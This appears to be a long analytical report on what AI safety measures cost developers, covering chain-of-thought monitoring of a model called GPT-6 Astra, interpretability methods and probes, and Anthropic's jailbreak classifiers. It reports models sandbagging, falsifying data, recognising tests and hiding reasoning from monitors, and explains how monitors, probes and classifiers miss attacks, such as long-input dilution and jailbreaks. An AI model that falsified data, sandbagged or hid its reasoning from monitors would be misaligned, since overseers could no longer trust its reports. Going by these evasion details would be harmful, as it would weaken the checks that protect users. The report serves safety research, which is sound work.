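The last row concerns a serious weakness, because if a model can deliberately do badly on a test without anyone noticing, developers may underestimate how dangerous it is. Reading the answers as well as the reasoning does not solve this, since a deliberate mistake looks much like an accidental one. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably. But Astra did badly on purpose because OpenAI told it to, and the tests do not show that it would do so on its own.

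Two findings are more reassuring. When a hidden task was hard enough to require written reasoning, Astra could not conceal the work from a monitor that saw everything. A monitor can also often recognize a destructive action from the action itself. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, almost no destructive actions escaped a monitor that read actions as well as reasoning. OpenAI had set that monitor to catch as much as possible, which meant more false alarms. A monitor in daily use cannot raise so many. OpenAI's own system ranks its alerts and pages the security team only for the most urgent ones, and Astra sometimes avoided the top rank. This weakness exists partly because reviewing alerts takes people's time, which limits how many false alarms a company can tolerate.

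OpenAI justified the release by saying that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. However, a monitor could flag fewer problems in a model because that model is harder to monitor. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have been less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, since Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's in other tests. Still, some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

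### Reasoning without text

Two days before the release, critics had already identified a possible cause in Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes how part of the model's architecture uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped Transformer, which passes a token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. A 60-layer model that runs a block of 20 of its layers four times can carry out about 120 steps for each token without adding any layers. The results passed around the loop are numbers that people cannot read.

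The appeal of looped models is mostly commercial. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50 to 90% less computing power, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of advanced models. Hidden reasoning is also harder for a competitor to copy and use to train a cheaper model. Kahn also mentions Prefix Sliding, which saves computation by discarding much of the middle of a chain of thought while the model works.

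Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 warning. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about competitors, who might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since restraint by OpenAI alone would not stop others.

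OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, doubts this. The doubt has some basis, because OpenAI found that control had increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and extra passes through a loop give a model more room for such work. Even if OpenAI is right about control, the loops may have contributed to the shorter reasoning, which caused most of the loss of monitorability. Outsiders could test this only if OpenAI trained a similar model without loops and published the comparison.

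Astra is therefore suggestive but incomplete evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI knew of models that were easier to monitor, including its own previous one, and released Astra anyway. Writing less and using loops both save money. But a more capable model may need to write less to solve the same problem, and OpenAI says it is still investigating why control increased so much. Nobody has shown that OpenAI knowingly accepted less monitorability in exchange for lower costs.

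### What developers have paid so far

No developer appears to have announced replacing a large model with a smaller, slower one to make its product easier to monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that such a replacement might become necessary as models improved and people used them for more important work. With Astra, it chose to release the less monitorable model and watch it more closely.

OpenAI has made some smaller sacrifices. It has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning completely. Such a mode would be faster and cheaper, but it would leave a monitor with only the model's actions to read. If Pachocki is right that OpenAI limited the loops, the company also gave up some efficiency, but it has not said how much.

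During training, many of OpenAI's reward signals come from graders, language models that read a transcript of each task. Graders would catch more cheating if the transcript included the chain of thought, but training on their scores might then teach the model to disguise its reasoning, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of what graders read, accepting that they will catch less cheating.

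This separation failed in some training runs for recent models, where graders saw the reasoning by accident, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewers at Redwood, a non-profit AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.

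The largest known expense is the monitoring itself. OpenAI already had monitors reading its employees' coding sessions and many of its training runs. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it extended them to all internal work in which Astra uses tools. It added a similar system for customers when it released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this system as covering all of Astra's external tool use, at a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

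The system card describes some exceptions. One of OpenAI's older developer interfaces is not covered because it does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, OpenAI can check each one but cannot connect them into a complete history or automatically pause the work.

The monitor also runs alongside the agent and does not make it wait for approval. OpenAI could have made the agent pause before each risky action until the monitor had finished, which would be safer but slower. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. It does not say why it chose this arrangement, though speed is an obvious advantage.

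Spending more on monitors cannot replace evidence that a model no longer writes down. OpenAI warns that similar losses in future models would soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, and it promises details in the coming months. It is also studying alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activations. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, another commentary on LessWrong, is more pessimistic and predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

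### Hidden reasoning and outside oversight

OpenAI lets its own monitors read Astra's raw reasoning but gives customers only summaries. Withholding the raw reasoning protects the company from rivals who might train their models on it. American companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of doing this.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing the reasoning to users could pressure a developer to train the reasoning to look safe, which might make it less honest. They therefore make no recommendation on whether to publish it. But this argument applies mainly to showing the reasoning to the public. A developer could let a few outside testers read the raw text in confidence with little risk of embarrassment or copying.

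Outsiders now depend on what each developer chooses to show them. For its December 2025 study, OpenAI compared its own models with three outside models whose full reasoning it could read. The only one from a leading American competitor was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was ten months old. AISI planned to use reasoning summaries to monitor Astra during tests of its hacking ability, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long runs. Customers running their own monitors would have the same problem if summaries were missing in ordinary use. The raw text can also be essential to investigators after an accident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened at Hugging Face.

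Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the test. At one reasoning setting, its chain of thought mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples. Apollo could not check whether Sol's had mentioned it as often, because OpenAI had not given it access to Sol's reasoning. It had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI could read both models' reasoning, and in its own simulated coding tasks it found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's.

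## Interpretability: transparent models and cheap probes

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers have more need to examine the calculations behind it. Interpretability researchers can build a transparent model, which would reveal the most but is very expensive, or analyse an ordinary model after training and try to list the concepts it uses. The cheapest option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to detect one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Google has put probes into its Gemini products. In Google's own tests, the probe also did its job better than the attempt to list a model's concepts, so low cost may not be the only reason to use it.

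### Models with most weights set to zero

An ordinary language model is hard to interpret partly because it is dense. Almost all of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are non-zero, so each unit connects to many others and takes part in unrelated calculations.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models with very few connections, which OpenAI trained to write Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many units, so it tends to represent each concept with a few dedicated units.

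The researchers tested this on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task alone. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the text. The circuit had to meet a fixed standard, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did very badly at the task.

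The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. To decide whether one list is nested inside another, a model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and such lists did make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Transparent models are attractive for oversight mainly because engineers could find a fault by studying the model instead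 of waiting for a test or a customer to trigger it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as an equally capable dense one. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Even for alignment research, he might accept only the sparse models at the low end of that range.

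Some of this expense comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else, so software that skips the zeros gives up most of the chip's speed. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement but argue that even specially designed chips could not close the gap. They consider training an interpretable frontier model this way infeasible.

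The researchers would still face technical problems if computation were free. They struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and each circuit they worked through by hand took about a day, even though the tasks were trivial. OpenAI therefore had no transparent version of ChatGPT to release, and would not have had one even without competitors.

A cheaper use of the method is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The researchers suggest applying the method to a narrow subject such as deception,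 which would cost much less than explaining everything a model does.

### An interpretable model for sale

Guide Labs, a company founded to build interpretable models, has tried a less extreme design. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), its chief executive, Adebayo, argues that reverse engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but no reliable way to steer the models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter language model that can link each token it writes to concepts people understand.

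As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, the model's internal state *h* is split into three parts just before each prediction:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* stands for concepts the company labelled in the training data, *u* for concepts the model found during training, and *ε* for the remainder. The last step of the prediction is linear, so the score of each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from these parts. If "gradient" scores 6, for example, 4 might come from a labelled concept for machine learning, 1.5 from a discovered concept and 0.5 from the remainder. A developer can also turn a concept up or down and see how the answer changes.

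Guide Labs compared the model with others of similar size on seven standard tests. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a test of school mathematics:

| Model | Training computation | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | About 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
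| OLMo 2 7B | About 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | About 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company says that Steerling-8B beats models trained on comparable budgets. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek overall, but is slightly behind both when GSM8K is excluded. On that test, Steerling-8B scores 44.4, LLaMA 2 scores 13.1 and DeepSeek scores 17.4. LLaDA, which took about as much computation to train as LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, is ten points ahead of Steerling-8B.

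These models also differ in their training data and design, so the scores do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Guide Labs ran a better comparison by training the same designs with and without the concept module, on budgets that ranged over a factor of 1,000. The interpretable versions were slightly worse at every budget, but the gap did not grow as budgets increased. Six months earlier, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had made a stronger claim for the company, reporting no sacrifice in performance.

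Closing even a small, steady gap in error can take a lot more computation. If a model's prediction error falls by 5% each time the developer doubles the training computation, and the interpretable version's error is always 2% higher, the interpretable version needs about 31% more computation to catch up. That would be a large increase for a frontier developer, though far smaller than the increase that weight-sparse models need.

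Steerling-8B also reveals less than a weight-sparse model. The concept module shows which concepts contributed to a token, but the layers before it are an ordinary network, and nobody can read how those layers compute the concepts. A post on the LessWrong forum, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the further objection that because Guide Labs trained the model to match labelled concepts, it might look interpretable even if those concepts don't determine its outputs. The linear last step partly answers this, since the concepts do add to the score, but a concept labelled "medicine" might also carry information about other things.

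### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Most developers would rather understand the models they already have. For this, many interpretability researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations down into recognisable concepts after training. If *x* is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates *x* as a sum:

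*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many patterns at once, so nearly all the amounts *a* are zero for any given token. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is active and try to name it. One pattern might respond to question marks and another to threats.

Nobody has a correct list of a model's concepts to check the dictionary against. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if autoencoders were a real advance, they should already help with some practical task. They tested whether autoencoders helped to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller models. The test requests came from different collections than the training requests and included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful.

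In the new test, a simple linear probe on the raw activations ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Classifiers that used a single pattern from the autoencoder were much worse. Those that used about 20 patterns did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

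The team had expected the opposite. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts would ignore accidental features of the training data that a probe with access to all the activations would learn. One reason for the result is that the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe that read the autoencoder's approximation of the activations also did worse on the new requests than one that read the activations themselves.

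The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the patterns that best separated harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find similar flaws with simpler methods.

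DeepMind's team made research on improving autoencoders a lower priority because of its own result and similar ones elsewhere. Smith and colleagues guessed that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, though they kept using them to investigate puzzling behaviour. The other studies are not wholly independent, since two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Even so, the researchers do not seem to have wanted to drop the method. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about similar experiments, says "we really wanted SAEs to win" and describes promising results that disappeared each time the researchers found a stronger method to compare with.

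### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives each token a score by multiplying every activation by a learned number and adding up the results, written *w* · *x*. The simplest version then averages these scores over all *n* tokens in the request:

score = (*w* · *x*₁ + *w* · *x*₂ + … + *w* · *x*ₙ)/*n* + *b*

Training on labelled examples sets the numbers in *w* and the constant *b*. A standard function, 1/(1 + *e*^−score), turns the score into a probability, and the developer picks a threshold above which to block or investigate the request. A probe adds little computation because the model already computes its activations when it processes the request.

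Averaging can make the probe miss harmful text in long requests. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and *b* is 0. The probe gives it a 98% probability of being harmful. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −2, the average falls to about −2 and the probability to 12%.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues found this weakness when they tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their averaging probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long inputs, most of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Four of these researchers had also worked on the comparison with autoencoders.

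A probe can avoid dilution by judging an input by its most suspicious passage instead of its average, but a long harmless input then has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One linear probe of this kind missed only 2% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of long harmless inputs. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that slides a ten-token window along the input, takes a weighted average within each window, and reports the highest one. The probe has learned to give the most informative tokens more weight. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs.

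The new probe was also cheap to develop. The team trained it on only 3,175 examples, none very long. An older design did about as well when the team trained it on long inputs, but that made training 22 times as expensive. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, then tried about 2,500 designs and found one that worked about as well as the team's own. Automated searches like this could lower what Leike calls the development tax.

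### The price of a probe, a language model and both

Kramár and colleagues note that using a language model as a monitor could double the cost of serving customers if the monitor is as capable as the model it reads. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much. The probe can clear plainly harmless requests, flag plainly harmful ones and pass the uncertain ones to the language model.

The table assumes that a language-model check costs as much as answering the request, and that the requests passed on are of average length:

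| Monitor | Extra computation | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 100% | 2.04% |
| Probe alone | Under 0.01% | 2.64% |
| Probe, with 8% of requests passed to Flash | About 8% | Lower than either alone |

Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean passing only about 2% of requests on to Flash. The differences in error are uncertain because the margins are wide and often overlap.

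The weighted error depends on how heavily Google counts each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary request. In an earlier version they counted it 50 times as heavily. With that earlier weighting, the probe wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short requests, compared with 0.7% under the later one, but missed 17% of short attacks, compared with 9%. It also beat Flash, with a weighted error of 0.88% to Flash's 1.32%. The team changed the weighting because too many attacks were getting through. A company that cares more about not annoying customers will therefore rate the probe more highly, but will also let more attacks through.

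Flash was clearly better in some of the tests. When another model had disguised attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. But on a collection of publicly known disguises, the probe missed only 2% and Flash missed 9%. Neither is secure against a determined attacker, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop one who keeps adapting.

Even a false positive rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe that blocks requests by itself. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, the probe catches about 91 of them and wrongly flags about 7,000 harmless requests. Combining the probe with a language model helps accuracy as well as cost, since the model can clear many of the wrongly flagged requests.

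### Whether commerce chose the shallowest tool

The main evidence that commercial pressure led to the choice of a probe is its low cost. Kramár and colleagues say they looked for something cheaper because running a language model on every request is expensive, and they designed the probe for a product with an enormous number of users. A probe also provides very little information, only a score for one question. It doesn't explain how Gemini interpreted the request or what it plans to do.

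But Google did not give up a better detector to save money. Linear probes were more accurate than autoencoders in tests by people who had spent years on autoencoders or hoped they would win. A weight-sparse Gemini was not available at any realistic price. Running a language model on everything was slightly more accurate than the probe alone by Google's current weighting, but combining the probe with some language-model checks did at least as well for a small fraction of the cost. Google would have given up some accuracy to save money if it had refused to pay for any language-model checks, but nothing in the paper suggests that it refused.

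Commercial pressure may have more influence on which questions researchers ask. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for a problem that someone has already thought of, such as cyberattack requests, which a company with millions of customers certainly has to deal with. Autoencoders were supposed to help people find things they had not thought to look for, and they did so on a small scale with the question marks in DeepMind's data. Comparing the two methods on recognising harmful requests hardly tests that ability. Kantamneni and colleagues also do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

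Smith and colleagues say they chose a measurable task because without one they could not tell whether autoencoders worked at all. They also wanted a task that other people cared about. University researchers might have made the same choice, so any role for commercial pressure is a guess. Still, if a laboratory keeps funding only the methods that do best on such tasks, it will get very good at detecting known problems and may neglect research that could reveal unknown ones.

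### Interpretability and release decisions

Some companies' policies require strong safeguards before they release a model with dangerous capabilities, and a cheap monitor such as a probe makes that condition easier to meet. Kramár and colleagues point to two releases from 2025 that came with extra protection against misuse. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model needed its stronger safeguards against help with biological and similar weapons. Google acknowledged in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model gave some help towards causing such harm. The findings on probes have since informed the monitoring of Gemini for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has studied probes for its misuse classifiers.

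In these cases the company judges a model's capabilities by testing what it can do, then uses the probe to make the model safer to offer. Interpretability would have a more direct influence if a company delayed or changed a model because of something researchers found inside it. OpenAI had a strong reason to want such evidence about GPT-6 Astra, but when it released the model, it was still only studying monitors that read activations.

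Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models trained on a narrow subject could eventually contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A probe could contribute too, but it would give weaker evidence about dangers its training examples did not cover. A company might accept a far higher extra cost for a safety case than for handling customers' requests, because it could pay for a thorough analysis once per model instead of millions of times a day.

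## Misuse classifiers and data retention

A safeguard that runs on every request has to be cheap, and customers will go elsewhere if it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic faced both problems with the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. The first version cost too much and refused too many harmless requests for commercial use. Engineers then made it far cheaper without any clear loss of protection. In June 2026, the company added another safeguard and began storing business customers' requests for 30 days, but within three months it gave in to customers who objected.

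### How the classifiers work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past this training. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a subject. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps to make a weapon and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to them.

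Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's remedy, a pair of classifiers that check each conversation from outside the model:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety.
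3. The developers train two more language models on these examples. One reads the customer's request. The other reads the answer while Claude is writing it, and after each token estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.
4. If either estimate passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer.

A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Even a small false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks, can matter. If a company receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.4% blocks 40,000 of them, and a rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000.

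False alarms disrupt agents more than people who ask single questions, because an agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one task. If each task takes 200 requests, and each request has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the classifier will interrupt 55% of tasks at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower. False alarms are also more common in some subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher will get more of them than a novelist.

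### A prototype too cautious to sell

Anthropic designed the prototype to put protection ahead of everything else. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model and invited 405 people to attack the system, for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody found a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One report seemed to be a success, but Anthropic traced it to a setup error that let Claude write up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged its answer.

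But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its website, that the prototype also used a lot of computation, and that a system with these problems "might be safer, but also might not be practical to deploy".

The team wrote many more examples of permitted content for the version it published in January 2025, and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It also set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one collection of real conversations, for instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point.

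In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% worked on Claude alone and 4.4% worked on Claude with the new classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

This version covered only chemical weapons. Classifiers of the same design with rules for all four kinds of weapon wrongly flagged about 1.74% of harmless requests on Claude.ai. Each added subject can bring more false alarms, which gives a developer a reason to keep the list of forbidden subjects short.

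Anthropic then let the public attack the chemical weapons version for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A 23.7% increase in computation is more than twice the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Leike, who had since moved to Anthropic, co-authored both this study and its 2026 successor.

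### Screening cheaply first

That successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that the cost and refusals of the 2025 system had "limited the deployment viability" of the design. Further testing had also shown that the system could miss harm that is visible only when a request and its answer are read together, because separate classifiers read the requests and the answers.

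The team's first remedy was an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer alongside the request. Attackers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often, but the new classifier used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers.

The team reduced this computation with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Only the larger one can refuse, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't affect the customer. The first classifier can therefore be weak and oversensitive. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from a newer, more efficient second stage, which by itself cut computation threefold.

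By then the first stage used about 77% of the remaining compute. The team replaced it with a linear probe, which uses almost none, and this cut compute to 23% of its previous level. The probe also passes only 5.5% of traffic to the next stage instead of 10%, which cuts the total to about 13%, an eightfold reduction.

Other developers have similar arrangements. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model for Gemini. They trace the idea to image-recognition software from 2001 that used a quick first test to dismiss most candidates. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide what a slower model, Safety Reasoner, examines, according to *Exstill* (2026), a preprint that proposes a chip for running language models. OpenAI sometimes runs this check in parallel with the answer so that customers don't have to wait for it.

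Cunningham and colleagues compared four of their own systems. A serious jailbreak here means one that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | Computation, compared with the older pair | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
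| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The company's claim that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is less convincing because the first figure is the uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations. In the team's own comparison, the older pair refused 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement is closer to a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The difference is 1,400 refusals a day on 10 million requests, which is a small drawback given the eightfold saving.

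### Whether cheaper meant weaker

The final system has the best record against attackers in the table, but the jailbreak counts are small. If it were no better than the older pair, we would expect 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but would still see one or none about 12% of the time. The data show no real difference between the final system and the cascade without a probe. The team also changed the questions, the rewards and the Claude model between some of the tests. Still, the final system is probably stronger than the 2025 design and no weaker than the more expensive cascade.

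On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, probably because the probe reads Claude's activations and the classifier reads the text. Averaging their scores caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than a more expensive pair of external classifiers. The search for a cheaper screen gave the team a second kind of evidence, which it might not have looked for with an unlimited budget.

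The cascade's stronger classifier checks only the requests that the probe flags, a limit that *Exstill* describes as the trade-off for saving computation. If the probe overlooks 2% of attacks, the whole system will miss at least 2%, however good the second stage is. Anthropic could remove this limit by running both stages on all traffic, but the second stage would then handle about 18 times as many requests, and the extra computation would rise from about 1% to 15–20%. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers catch more attacks at the same false positive rate, so a company willing to spend more could still get more protection.

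Even so, this is the clearest case so far of Christiano's second approach, which is to reduce the tax instead of persuading companies to accept it. The people who made the decision recorded that a safer design had been held back by its cost and refusals, and within about a year engineers had removed most of that obstacle. But money explains only part of their decision. A charity that gave Claude away would also have rejected a system that refused 44% of requests, because it would have been useless to many of the people it was meant to help.

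### What the classifiers leave out

All these systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not screen for fraud, cyberattacks or damage that an agent does on its own initiative. Anthropic seems to have chosen this subject more because its safety policy sets a threshold for such weapons than because of cost.

By 2026 the company also had to worry about cyberattacks. In April it announced a model called Mythos but restricted it mainly to people who defend computer systems. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that it was doing so largely because it had more confidence in its guardrails. When a safeguard allows a company to release a model, the revenue from that release can far exceed the cost of the safeguard.

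These guardrails activate in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. That is consistent with refusing 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests, and one with 100 would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal. The 5% figure is also an upper limit and includes any real misuse. Customers evidently still found the interruptions annoying enough to matter, because Anthropic designed the next version, Fable 5.1, to reduce both false alarms and the cost of tokens, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*.

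### Misuse that no single request reveals

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot recognise a harmful project whose parts look ordinary. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. The use of stolen passwords is also hard to detect without a record of how the real customer normally behaves.

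Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of an ordinary user's requests touch on some sensitive technique, compared with 10% of an attacker's. One such request is weak evidence of misuse, but the chance that an ordinary user would send ten or more among 100 requests in a month is less than one in ten million. A provider that deletes every request as soon as it has answered cannot detect this pattern unless it keeps a running count. Even with a count, its staff could not check what the requests were about or search old ones for patterns they learned to recognise later.

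Anthropic's prospectus describes an attack that the company detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus also warns that customer identity checks vary with the channel through which customers access the model. Records of an account's activity are more useful when the provider knows little about its owner.

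Many businesses buy AI services under zero data retention, a contract term that forbids the provider to store their requests or the model's answers. Some must follow rules about who may see certain material, such as legal advice or drug-safety reports. A bank or hospital that lets another company hold its data may also have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and arrange audits. Stored data can also be stolen, including the records Anthropic keeps to catch attackers.

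### The 30-day rule

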